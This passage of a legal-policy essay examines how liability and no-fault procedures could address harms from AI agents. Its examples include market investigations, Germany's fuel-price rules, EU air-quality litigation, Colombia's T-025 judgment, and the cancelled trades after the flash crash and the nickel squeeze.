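- Joint wrongdoers can each have to pay when their wrongful acts combine to cause a single harm. But the claimant must show what each one contributed, which requires a record of what passed between the agents at every handover.

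Even a single agent can involve several companies, because specialist agents largely run on models from outside suppliers (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025).

Not everyone thinks tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, needs rebuilding to handle such outcomes. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI is uniquely disruptive. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, and he compares the difficulty of proving causation to what courts already handle in medical malpractice cases. This seems right for many claims. The child's parents could sue the clinic over the wrong dose without having to explain how three programs misread a number. But Herbosch accepts that AI raises distinctive problems in complex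 systems, and agents from several companies that combine as they run are a strong example of such a system.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. When three companies' systems interact, the wording seems broad enough to deny all three this defence, although Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which company loses it. More importantly, each company keeps its other defences, including that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than somebody else. A company can therefore still try to blame another company's AI. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so it does not help a buyer against a thousand sellers whose pricing was already lawful.

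Srinivasan proposes that regulators require every handover to be logged and every agent to have an identity traceable to its developer. Legislators would also decide who pays, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption looks like the most useful part for a claimant, because it would give her a respondent before she has seen any logs. It could be hard on a small developer whose agent called a much larger company's faulty tool, so the developer would need a realistic way to recover the money from that company.

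### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have occasionally compensated people who could not prove which company had harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant. Around two hundred companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. In 1988 the same court clarified that a company owes only its own share, even if others can't pay. If Sindell's loss was $1 million and she sued companies with 70% of the market, she could collect at most $700,000.

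An applicant might be in a similar position if five vendors sold near-identical screening models and the employers she applied to refused to say which ones they had used. *Sindell* would fit the clinic less well, because the three companies' products did quite different jobs and had no common market by which to divide liability.

The buyer knows who the thousand sellers are, and all of them contributed. Market shares could still help a court divide damages among them, but the buyer would first have to show that they did something unlawful. In *Sindell*, the alleged wrong was selling an unsafe and poorly tested drug.

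### Matching the outcome to a route

The table sets out where each type of outcome offers something to challenge.

| Outcome | What to challenge | Where the route gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Many lenders or employers rely on one score (EU) | The score, under *SCHUFA* | Each gives it only modest weight, or they use separate models |
| Several agents at one employer produce a biased result (US) | The whole process, as one employment practice | The steps can be separated, or no protected group is worse off |
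| Many employers use one hiring vendor (US) | The vendor, as the employers' agent | The vendor's tool played no real part in the rejections |
| Competitors use one pricing vendor (US) | The pooling of confidential data, or use of the tool where a statute bans it | Each firm bought the tool independently and no data passed between them |
| Competitors' separate programs react to one another (US) | A hidden agreement, if there are facts to suggest one | There was no agreement |
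| An agency lets small harms pile up (US) | A specific act that the law requires of it | The law sets only a general goal |
| Agents of several companies cause an injury | The company that put the agents to use, then the developers | Nobody logged the handovers, or nobody was at fault |

Even a complete win may change only one contributor to the outcome. In the example of the five employers, each rejects 60% of applicants using the same model, so 60% of people get no interview anywhere. If a court makes one employer drop the model and decide independently, and that employer still rejects 60%, the share of people rejected by all five falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. That is still far above the 7.8% that five independent employers would produce. If the court instead orders the vendor to remove an unfair penalty, and all five employers use the corrected model with the same rejection rate, 60% of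 applicants still get no interview. The correction may get our applicant an interview, but another applicant would then be rejected in her place.

The RealPage judgment could turn out the same way. It stops one vendor from using other landlords' confidential data, but landlords can still buy software that reacts to advertised rents. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high without rivals' confidential data. A tenant who wants compensation for past rent has good reason to pursue the vendor, but winning may not lower the rent she pays afterward.

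## Procedures that examine a state of affairs instead of a decision

A tenant may care more about next year's rent than about compensation for last year's, and so need a procedure that deals with the rent level itself. Two kinds of procedure can do this for an outcome that nobody decided. In a market inquiry, an authority examines whether a market is working badly, and it can order changes even if nobody in the market has broken the law. In the other kind, the law limits the outcome, such as the amount of soot in a street's air, and a public authority has to keep it within that limit no matter who makes the soot. Both procedures require somebody with enough power to change the outcome.

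### How a British market investigation starts

Under Part 4 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can refer a market for investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market "prevents, restricts or distorts competition". A feature can be the market's structure or the conduct of sellers, buyers or a seller's customers. The Act defines conduct to include failures to act, "whether or not intentional", and "any other unintentional conduct".

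This removes the defence that works well in American cartel cases. If the thousand sellers were all British, the investigation would continue even after they proved that they had never agreed on anything. If the feature is conduct, the CMA can also investigate it across several markets at once, which would suit a pricing program used by both booksellers and yarn shops.

In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a study of road fuel and found that supermarkets' average margins had risen by 6 pence a litre between 2019 and 2022, which cost drivers about £900 million in 2022. Asda and Morrisons had each set higher target margins, and their rivals had raised prices too instead of undercutting them. The CMA didn't need to allege a cartel to report this. It recommended a public scheme for live fuel prices and closer monitoring of the market.

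A buyer can't refer a market for investigation herself. Only the CMA and some sector regulators, such as those for energy and water, can do that, or ministers if they are not satisfied with a refusal. But a consumer body designated by the government, such as Citizens Advice or Which?, can make a super-complaint explaining why a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA then has 90 days to publish what it will do, if anything, and its reasons.

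A second, less well-known route is to argue, while the CMA is already studying a market, that it should go on to a full investigation. Anyone can do this, though the CMA can ignore frivolous arguments. If the CMA proposes not to investigate, it must publish that proposal and consult the people whose interests its decision would substantially affect, giving reasons as far as practicable. This doesn't oblige the CMA to investigate, but it does turn inaction into a reasoned decision, which neither Bart nor the applicant with forty rejections has had so far.

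### What a British investigation can order

Once the CMA refers a market, its chair sets up a separate group to decide the case. The group first decides whether any feature of the market harms competition. If one does, the group decides what the CMA should do, what to recommend to others, and what the remedy should fix. The Act counts higher prices, lower quality, less choice and less innovation as harm to customers. The group must aim for as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable, and it may consider benefits that customers would lose because of the remedy.

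In its 2014 report on cement, the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, concluded that the market's structure and the behaviour of the three largest producers in Great Britain allowed them to coordinate, which kept prices up. This was very close to tacit collusion. The Commission didn't have to prove that a cartel existed, so it could directly address what made coordination easy. It ordered the largest producer to sell a plant, delayed the publication of industry sales data, and stopped suppliers from announcing price rises in general letters to all their customers.

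Market investigations are slow. The CMA's markets guidance (2026) allows up to 12 months for a preliminary study and 18 for an investigation, which can be extended by 6. Putting remedies in place can take another 6 months, or up to 10 with an extension. The full process, with every extension, could therefore take 46 months, or longer if the CMA first runs a trial of the remedy. The CMA can skip the study, but then the group running the investigation has to learn about the market from the beginning.

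Anyone aggrieved by a decision can go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews whether the decision was lawful and properly reasoned but does not decide the case afresh. The dispute over payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses their job, is an example. Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about the insurance in September 2005. In January 2009 the Competition Commission found that lenders who sold it together with the loan faced little competition, and decided to ban them from selling it to the borrower for seven days after the loan. Barclays challenged the ban, and in October 2009 the Tribunal sent it back to the Commission, which had not properly considered the inconvenience to borrowers of buying the insurance separately. The Commission considered that inconvenience and reached the same conclusion a year later. The ban took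 effect in April 2012, more than six years after the super-complaint.

In January 2026 the government consulted on merging the study and the investigation into a single process, and on moving final decisions from independent panel members to committees of the CMA's board. The changes could save a lot of time, but they would also weaken a safeguard for the firms, because the people who decide a case are currently not the ones who chose to open it.

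### Germany's fuel wholesalers

Germany added a similar tool to its competition act in 2023. Section 32f lets the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, act against a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition" after completing a sector inquiry. As enacted, the section treated a malfunction as continuing if it had lasted or kept recurring for three years and was unlikely to end within two more. The statute listed both uniform and coordinated conduct as possible causes, so the authority again did not need to show an agreement.

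Under the 2023 procedure, after the sector inquiry, the authority first had to issue a decision that a malfunction existed. It could then order remedies such as access to data, particular contract terms or the organisational separation of parts of a business. It could impose these only on companies that had contributed significantly to the malfunction, and only if ordinary competition law was likely to be inadequate.

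In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt published its inquiry into refineries and fuel wholesaling. It had found no specific violation of competition law, but it was worried about Argus Media and S&P Global, which don't sell fuel but publish detailed, current information about wholesale prices. If every wholesaler can see every other's prices, a discount wins few customers before rivals match it, so wholesalers have less reason to offer one. That March, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) opened its first proceeding under section 32f to examine this risk and the possibility that some traders manipulate the published prices. Its president, Andreas Mundt, argued that traditional competition law "reaches its limits" when structural conditions cause the problem.

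That May the authority ordered both price services to hand over information, and they went to court. By the end of April 2026 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court had suspended the order against Argus, according to the authority's release *Gericht stoppt Untersuchung des Kraftstoffgroßhandels*. The judges doubted that section 32f gives the authority power to compel answers. They also took the provisional view that the authority could not make the services help cure a malfunction, even a proven one, because the services only supply news about the market. The authority appealed to the Federal Court of Justice and said it could not continue without the information. The main hearing was scheduled for July, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stoppt Sprit-Überprüfung des Kartellamts vorerst* (2026).

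So Germany's first no-fault case stalled at the stage of asking questions. The court's second doubt is more serious for emergent outcomes. A feedback loop may be easiest to break at a party that only carries information between competitors, but a law on that market may not be able to bind that party.

Meanwhile the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, and parliament passed a package of fuel measures that took effect on 1 April 2026. Rengier and Preetz (2026) describe in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* how the package widened section 32f for every sector, not just fuel. The authority no longer has to separately decide that a malfunction exists before ordering remedies. It can direct remedies at any company, with no explicit requirement that the company contributed to the malfunction, and it no longer has to show that ordinary competition law would fall short. But the Düsseldorf court expressly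 applied its suspension to the new version too. In July, according to the news report *Ölkonzerne ziehen wegen Benzinpreis-Prüfung vor Gericht*, the cabinet approved another amendment to the competition act, which the economics minister said should make fuel investigations easier.

Another part of the package, the new section 29a, has moved faster. It forbids powerful refiners and wholesalers to charge prices that unreasonably exceed their costs and requires them to disclose those costs. If the authority shows that a company's costs are well above what is customary, the company has to justify them. By June the authority had opened cases against the twelve companies that own Germany's refineries, according to wallstreet-online's *Kartellamt*. Two of them challenged the demands for information, and here the Düsseldorf court declined to suspend the duty to answer, as the authority reports in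 *Kraftstoffpreise im Juli*. These cases concern what each company charges, a more familiar kind of complaint. The comparison suggests that a legislature creating a no-fault inquiry should spell out the power to demand information at least as carefully as the power to order remedies.

### One price rise a day

The package also regulated pump prices directly. Since April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but they can cut them at any time. Breaking the rule can cost up to €100,000. The limit applies to every station, without any finding that one of them did something wrong.

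It certainly changed how prices move. In *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), the authority reports that the average station now changes its price just under eight times a day, while some used to change theirs up to 50 times. Prices jump by about 7.3% at noon, and nearly 80% of that increase is gone by six in the evening. Fuel is cheapest just before noon. In Koblenz, for example, a litre of diesel averaged €2.13 shortly after eleven in the morning and €2.38 an hour later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *12-Uhr-Regel*.

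The federal government's first evaluation of the rule found that prices were steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. The economic research institute ZEW had already said in April that the rule raises average prices. In September the motoring club ADAC called for its abolition, as Deutschlandfunk's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports. Austria has had a similar rule for about fifteen years. Of the Austrian studies that Rengier and Preetz cite, some find benefits, some find higher margins, and a recent one finds no statistically significant effect on prices.

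The rule could backfire. A station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon cannot raise it again until the next day, so it has a reason to hesitate before cutting. At noon it has to choose a price high enough to cover any rise in its costs over the next 24 hours, and it knows exactly when its rivals will be making the same choice. A regulator that limits how often pricing programs may raise their prices could likewise help them move their prices together. The German figures don't prove that the rule backfired, because a war and a temporary tax cut were also affecting fuel prices in those months.

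Enforcement has been patchy because the package left it to the sixteen federal states. Deviations from the rule rose again in July, but *Kartellamt ringt mit Raffinerien um Preisdaten* reports that nearly 88% of those since April fell between 11:50 and 12:10. That pattern looks more like badly set clocks than defiance. In December the cabinet adopted a draft law to cap pump prices, but parliament had not yet voted on it. Under the draft, the authority would calculate the maximum every working day from wholesale costs, taxes and a margin for the station (pressecop24, *KABINETT BESCHLIESST SPRITPREISDECKEL*, 2026). Such a cap would go further than the noon rule by limiting the price itself, though every station could still charge exactly the maximum.

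### Orders against firms that broke no law

Companies object that a no-fault inquiry can lead to severe orders against them even if they followed the rules. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company while parliament was considering the package, point out that the new section 32f, as worded, would allow an order against a firm that merely operates in a malfunctioning market. The 2023 version went through fourteen months of debate, but the revision took two weeks. Rengier and Preetz think the authority will have to read the section in line with the constitutional principles of fault and proportionality, and they cite scholars who doubt that EU law permits national orders against purely structural problems. The fuel industry's association also denies that there is an excess to remedy. It says that before taxes and other state charges, diesel prices rose less in Germany than in most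 of the European countries it compared.

The main reply is Mundt's argument about structural conditions. If each company is acting lawfully and the joint result is still bad, waiting for a violation means leaving that result in place permanently. An order about future conduct also isn't a punishment. Like a new speed limit, it doesn't find anyone guilty of past wrongdoing.

This reply is convincing for mild orders, such as delaying the publication of sales data. It is less convincing for an order to sell a factory, which the owner will experience as a penalty whatever its legal label. The severity of an order should therefore depend on the evidence that it will work and on whether a milder one would be enough. Barclays' case is a fair model because the firm got a real hearing on whether the ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and the ban survived.

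The hardest case is an order against a firm that did not contribute to the problem. The authority then needs to explain why this firm, and not one of the contributors, should bear the cost. Being able to fix the problem cheaply may be a good enough reason to make a price service publish a week later, but it would be a poor reason to issue an order against a small petrol station that had never followed anybody's prices.

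### A legal limit on a street's air

In a market inquiry, the authority decides both whether something is wrong and what to do about it. European air-quality law sets numerical limits in advance that define when something is wrong. Thousands of cars, boilers and factories pollute the air in a city street, nearly all of them lawfully, and most would make no measurable difference alone. Since 2005 EU law has allowed the daily average of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, to exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre on no more than 35 days a year. Since 2010 the annual average of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from diesel engines, may not exceed 40 micrograms per cubic metre.

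Dieter Janecek lived on Munich's central ring road, some 900 metres from a measuring station where air pollution exceeded the legal limit on far more than the permitted 35 days in both 2005 and 2006. He asked a court to order the authorities to draw up an action plan, and did not have to name any driver responsible for the pollution. In *Janecek* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that people directly affected by a risk of exceeding the limit can demand such a plan.

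The judgment addresses the problem that the environmental group in Utah faced, which lost because it could not point to a specific act that the law required. In EU law, a reading above the limit creates a duty to write a plan, and a court can order the authorities to do so. The judges left the plan's contents largely to the authorities, who had to choose measures that would minimize the risk of exceeding the limit and gradually reduce pollution, but could weigh opposing interests.

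A legal limit also makes the evidence much simpler, because the resident needs only the reading, not a baseline or a simulation. That reading depends on where the authority puts its instruments, so the Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case from Brussels, that residents can challenge the siting of measuring stations and that a breach at one station is enough.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, tested in court how much a government's plan has to achieve. In 2010, 40 of the UK's 43 air-quality zones broke a limit for nitrogen dioxide, and under the government's plans some were not expected to comply until 2025. In 2014 the Court of Justice confirmed that the limit obliges states to achieve a result, and in April 2015 the UK Supreme Court ordered new plans by the end of the year. The High Court rejected the new plan in November 2016. The government had relied on over-optimistic figures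 for diesel emissions, and the judge held that a plan must aim for compliance by the soonest possible date and make compliance likely, not merely possible. In February 2018 the same court found the next plan partly unlawful because it required too little of dozens of local authorities.

A plan to clean the air is itself a decision, or a set of them, about who bears the burden. Other people can therefore contest it in the ordinary way, even though nobody decided how dirty the air would be. When German cities had to consider banning older diesel cars, the owners had a specific measure to object to, and in 2018 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that such bans were lawful only if they were proportionate.

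### How long compliance took

Munich met the PM10 limit in 2012, seven years after it took effect and four years after Janecek won. Germany took longer to meet the nitrogen dioxide limit, and first reported meeting every limit throughout the country in 2024, fourteen years after the nitrogen dioxide limit took effect. In the UK, 33 of the 43 zones were still over the annual limit for nitrogen dioxide in 2019, although ClientEarth had won three times by then. The number fell to five in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic.

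Reluctance caused some of the delay. Bavaria refused to carry out a court order to prepare for diesel bans in Munich. A court fined it, but the money went from the state's budget into the state's own treasury. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that judges could jail officials instead only if national law gave a sufficiently clear basis for it. France's highest administrative court took a more practical approach in 2021, ordering the state to pay €10 million for a six-month delay and sending most of the money to public bodies that monitor air pollution.

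But the duty-holder often lacked the powers that the duty required. A city can reroute traffic and buy cleaner buses, while the EU sets emission standards for cars and national governments set fuel taxes. Many diesel cars also gave off far more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the official tests. Suppose a street has a reading of 60 micrograms against a limit of 40, and traffic accounts for 35 of the 60. The city needs to cut the traffic's share by 20, or 57%. If buses make up 5 of the 35 and the city controls nothing else, it will miss the limit by 15 even after scrapping every bus. (These figures are invented, but they are the kind of sum that the planners faced.)

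The courts' rulings had an effect, though they could not clean the air by themselves, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the steady replacement of old cars. They made governments publish forecasts that others could check, and gave them reason not to write plans that were bound to fail.

Directive 2024/2881, which member states must put into national law by 11 December 2026, cuts the annual limit for nitrogen dioxide from 40 to 20 micrograms, starting in 2030. Authorities must start planning before the deadline if readings suggest they will miss it. Places with particular difficulties can apply for extra time, in some cases until 2040. The directive also lets people claim compensation if an authority's intentional or negligent breach of certain duties has damaged their health. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2022 that the old directives gave them no such right. To get compensation,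 a claimant will have to prove that the polluted air made her ill, which is difficult and is not required when she only asks for a plan.

### Colombia's unconstitutional state of affairs

Colombia's Constitutional Court went further and applied the idea to failures by a whole state. Armed conflict had driven millions of Colombians from their homes. They were legally entitled to help, but the money and responsibility for it were split among many agencies. Anyone in Colombia can file a *tutela*, a short claim that asks a judge for quick protection of a constitutional right. So many displaced people filed them that some officials began to treat a court order as a normal step in applying for aid. Each successful claim moved one family up the queue but didn't help the people behind it.

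In judgment T-025 of January 2004 the Court joined 108 of these claims, from 1,150 families, and declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs". It looked at whether violations of rights were widespread, whether authorities had long failed to act, and whether they had neglected to pass the necessary laws or budgets. It also asked whether the solution required several bodies to work together, and whether the courts would be overwhelmed if everyone affected sued. No particular official had to be at fault. The Court ordered the government to work out what its promises would cost, find the money, and guarantee minimum protection in the meantime.

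The Court then kept the case open. It held public hearings, adopted indicators of whether displaced people actually enjoyed their rights, and issued many further orders. César Rodríguez-Garavito, a legal scholar who studied the effects, found in 2011 that spending had risen sharply and that agencies had begun to coordinate, but that most displaced people were still poor and badly housed. Twenty years after the judgment, the Court had not declared the unconstitutional state of affairs over.

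For many families, that was a failure. The same Court declared an unconstitutional state of affairs in Colombia's prisons in 1998. It ordered a programme of building and renovation but supervised it much less than its orders on displacement. Overcrowding persisted, and the Court made a new declaration in 2013. Supervision didn't solve displacement either, but it kept producing figures and deadlines, and officials had to appear and explain themselves.

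A serious objection to this is that judges have no special skill in running a housing programme, and that a court directing public money is deciding which other needs will go unmet. T-025 partly avoids this objection by leaving the choice of policies to the government, much as *Janecek* left the choice of measures to Bavaria. But the less the court prescribes, the easier it is for the government to comply only on paper.

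### Using the procedures on AI agents

| Procedure | Who can start it | What somebody must show | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation | The CMA, a sector regulator or a minister; consumer bodies can prompt it | A feature of a market harms competition | The CMA, which can give orders to firms |
| Section 32f in Germany | The competition authority, after a sector inquiry | Competition in the market is malfunctioning | The authority, which can give orders to firms |
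| EU air-quality limits | Residents and environmental groups, in court | A reading above the limit | The authority that must write the plan |
| Unconstitutional state of affairs in Colombia | The Constitutional Court, when people claim their rights | Widespread violations that involve many public bodies | The public bodies together |

The British market investigation can already be used for prices that AI agents set. Unintentional conduct is enough, so it doesn't matter whether an agent can intend anything or whether its owner foresaw the result. Evidence like the study of German petrol margins would be a good reason to open a case. The CMA could also require sellers to produce the instructions they gave their agents, which made a large difference to prices in the laboratory and which outsiders could not get. Section 32f would fit the thousand sellers equally well in principle, but until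 the higher courts rule on the demands for information, the German authority may be unable to demand those instructions.

Slow investigations are a bigger problem with agents than with cement, because a seller can replace its pricing agent in an afternoon. An investigation that takes 18 months may accurately describe software that nobody uses any more. The CMA would do better to aim its orders at conditions that outlast a particular program, such as how quickly rivals' prices become visible or who supplies most of the agents.

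A market inquiry does little for a job applicant with forty rejections from employers that use the same company's screening software. The inquiry is meant to protect competition and customers, and she is not a customer of the employers or the software company. An investigation of the market for screening software might find that too few suppliers serve too many employers, and a remedy might then help her, though that would not be its purpose.

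A limit that someone has a duty to meet would suit her better, but no law sets one for outcomes of this kind. A legislature would have to choose what to measure, perhaps the share of qualified applicants whom every large employer in a region rejects. It would also have to set a number, require employers or vendors to report their results, and give some body the power to order changes when the limit is exceeded. Each of these steps is harder than it was for air quality, where instruments already existed and doctors could say roughly what level does harm. Someone would also need to check how employers meet the limit, since they could lower the figure by inviting people to interviews they don't intend to take seriously. In a marketplace that one company runs, a contract could create the duty without legislation.

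Colombia's procedure applies only to failures by the state, but those failures may involve AI agents. If several agencies used similar AI agents to check claims for housing, benefits and health care, and the same families kept losing all three, each agency might be able to defend its own decisions. A court with this power could join the families' claims, treat the pattern as a single violation, and make the agencies report to it until the pattern changed. In most countries the families would have to contest each refusal separately.

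## Halting or undoing an outcome

A court that supervises a government for twenty years, or an authority that studies a market for eighteen months, can do little about an outcome that is over in half an hour. Someone who can act that fast can halt the activity, cancel the results afterwards, or let them stand and find somebody to compensate the people who lost. Ideally, the halt comes from a circuit breaker, which is a rule that stops the activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Each choice has drawbacks, and they fall on different people. Financial exchanges have tried all three, partly because they keep detailed records and their prices can go wrong very quickly.

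### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on bad news about European debt when a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures (agreements to trade later at a price fixed now) that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and were soon trading them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

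Share prices followed. The staffs of two federal regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, reconstructed the day. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a fall of more than 5% within minutes and a similarly rapid recovery. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, a few of them to a penny. Dealers who had to offer a price at all times had posted placeholders, known as stub quotes, so far from the market that they never expected to trade at them. When the real buyers withdrew, a placeholder was sometimes the only bid left to fill an order to sell at the best available price.

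At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The halt seems to have worked very well, as the price rebounded afterward. In the share market, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were moving too fast, while other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. Some people thought the slowdown made things worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought it gave buyers time to arrive. Regulators soon introduced a rule that every American market would stop trading a share for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes.

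A threshold that everyone can see may make people rush to trade before it shuts them out. China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5% paused trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 7% ended it for the day. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended the breaker that week. The two thresholds were probably too close together, since after the pause, anyone who wanted to sell had to do so before the market fell another 2 percentage points.

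### The 60% line

After the market closed on the day of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also agreed to cancel some trades under rules for "clearly erroneous" ones. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. values, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Almost two-thirds of the 5.5 million shares in those trades had sold for less than a dollar, according to the blog post *the 2010 flash crash* (2018). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

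Sales at a penny were indefensible, but the exchanges needed a cutoff for cancelling trades. They chose 60% that evening, when they could already see the trades. The SEC later complained that the process had not been transparent to traders.

Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m. and had recovered to $39 by the close. The cutoff for cancelling trades is then $16. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $15.90 gets them back. Someone who sold 1,000 at $16.10, 20 cents higher, keeps her $16,100 but loses shares worth $39,000, which leaves her $22,900 worse off than if she had held on.

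Canceling trades could hurt a buyer too. Suppose he bought 1,000 shares at $15.90 and sold them two minutes later at $30, for a profit of $14,100. The exchanges cancel his purchase, but his sale stands because it was only 25% below $40. He now owes 1,000 shares he doesn't have. Buying them at $39 leaves him with a loss of $9,000, although he was one of the few people willing to buy during the sell-off.

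FOW quotes the regulators' finding that, during the crash, some firms whose automated systems had shut down were considering whether a cancellation would leave them holding one side of a trade. In their announcement of the final report, reposted as *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), the regulators observed that uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can affect traders' strategies. A promise to rescue sellers afterwards can therefore deter the buyers who might have prevented the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a scholarly paper, found that trading conditions worsened after 6 May, and more so for shares with cancelled trades. But those shares had also fallen the most, and according to the paper, the deterioration is difficult to attribute directly to the crash.

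In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds. For an event involving more than twenty stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price, which would have put the cutoff in the example at $28. They would still have cancelled a sale at $27.90 but not one at $28.10. However, both sellers can look up the cutoff before they trade, and anyone who thinks it is in the wrong place can object before knowing which side of it she will be on. The buyer could also have waited to resell until he knew whether his purchase would stand.

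Price bands, which the exchanges phased in from 2013, mostly remove the need to cancel trades. For large companies' shares, the band during most of the day is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The SEC had already banned stub quotes in November 2010, as SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* recounts. Bands can also disrupt trading. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Because some of those shares were also paused, traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth.

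### A culprit five years later

The day after the final report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", which was reasonable given the evidence then available. In April 2015, however, British police acting at the request of American prosecutors arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if there were far more sellers than there were. This practice is called spoofing, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to it and to wire fraud.

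Sarao had been doing this on the day of the crash, but he switched his program off a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed, so his conviction doesn't mean the crash was one man's decision. It does show that an outcome nobody seems to have decided can involve deliberate manipulation. The exchanges were right to cancel sales made at a penny without waiting to identify him, because they needed to know only the price. A claim for damages against a manipulator requires knowing who he was, and here it helped that the trading records still existed five years later.

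### Nickel above $100,000

The London Metal Exchange (LME) faced a harder choice in March 2022. Nickel for delivery in three months had been trading at under $30,000 a tonne. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of a shortage, and on 7 March the price closed at $48,078. By 06:08 the next morning it had reached $101,365. The LME suspended nickel trading at 08:15, and at 12:05 it announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the High Court's judgment on the case, puts the total value of the cancelled trades at around $12 billion.

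Later investigation pointed to a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, had taken short positions in nickel, which lose money when the price rises. As the price rose, they had to buy contracts to limit their losses, and their buying pushed it up further. Other traders knew from press rumours that somebody was in trouble. Nobody chose the price of $101,365, though many people hoped the price would rise.

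The LME's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees both sides of every trade, so it collects a deposit, called margin, from firms whose positions are losing money. A firm short of 1,000 tonnes would have owed roughly another $32 million if the price used to calculate its margin had risen from $48,078 to $80,000 a tonne. LME Clear calculated that it would need another $19.75 billion from across the market by nine in the morning, and it expected at least five member firms to default. In what its chief executive called a "death spiral", it would then have had to take over their short positions and buy nickel to close them once trading resumed, which would have raised the price and perhaps bankrupted more firms.

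At nine that morning, about 25 executives met online and considered four options.

| Option | Why they rejected or chose it |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and collect margin at the new prices | Likely to cause several defaults at once |
| Let the trades stand and collect margin at the previous day's closing price | Only $570 million more to collect, but too little protection if a firm defaulted on a trade at up to $100,000 |
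| Keep the trades but change their prices | Would force people into bargains they had not made |
| Cancel the trades | Chosen |

The LME also had to decide which trades to cancel. The American exchanges had chosen by price, but the LME chose by time, because nobody at the meeting could say when the market had stopped being orderly. The close on 7 March was the last point they trusted, so they cancelled trades from shortly after midnight, when the price was still below $50,000. But a trader who had bought nickel at two in the morning and sold it at five had both trades cancelled, whereas the American exchanges' 60% threshold could cancel one and leave him with the other. The LME's cancellation could still do that if he had made one of the trades elsewhere.

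### What the judges reviewed

Elliott Associates, an investment fund, had expected nickel to rise and bought options to buy it at prices from $23,000 to $27,000. It agreed sales between 04:23 and 08:07 that morning, and said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profit. Jane Street, a trading firm, said it lost about $15 million. Both asked the High Court to review the LME's decision. The court could do so because the LME, though a profit-making company, acts as a regulator. They lost in November 2023. Elliott appealed and lost again in October 2024. Lord Justice Males (2024) gave the Court of Appeal's reasons in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange*.

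Elliott's first problem was the LME's rulebook, which allowed the exchange to cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate. Everyone who trades on the exchange accepts those rules by contract, and legislation requires the LME to have such a power for "exceptional cases". Elliott argued that a more detailed European standard limited cancellations to technical malfunctions and required a published policy. Males answered that this standard covers only algorithmic trading, whereas people had agreed Elliott's trades between offices. A venue where programs trade must therefore publish its policy for cancellations under that standard, including how it will handle disputes. Males thought the general power needed no such policy, and that trying to define "exceptional" in advance might be undesirable.

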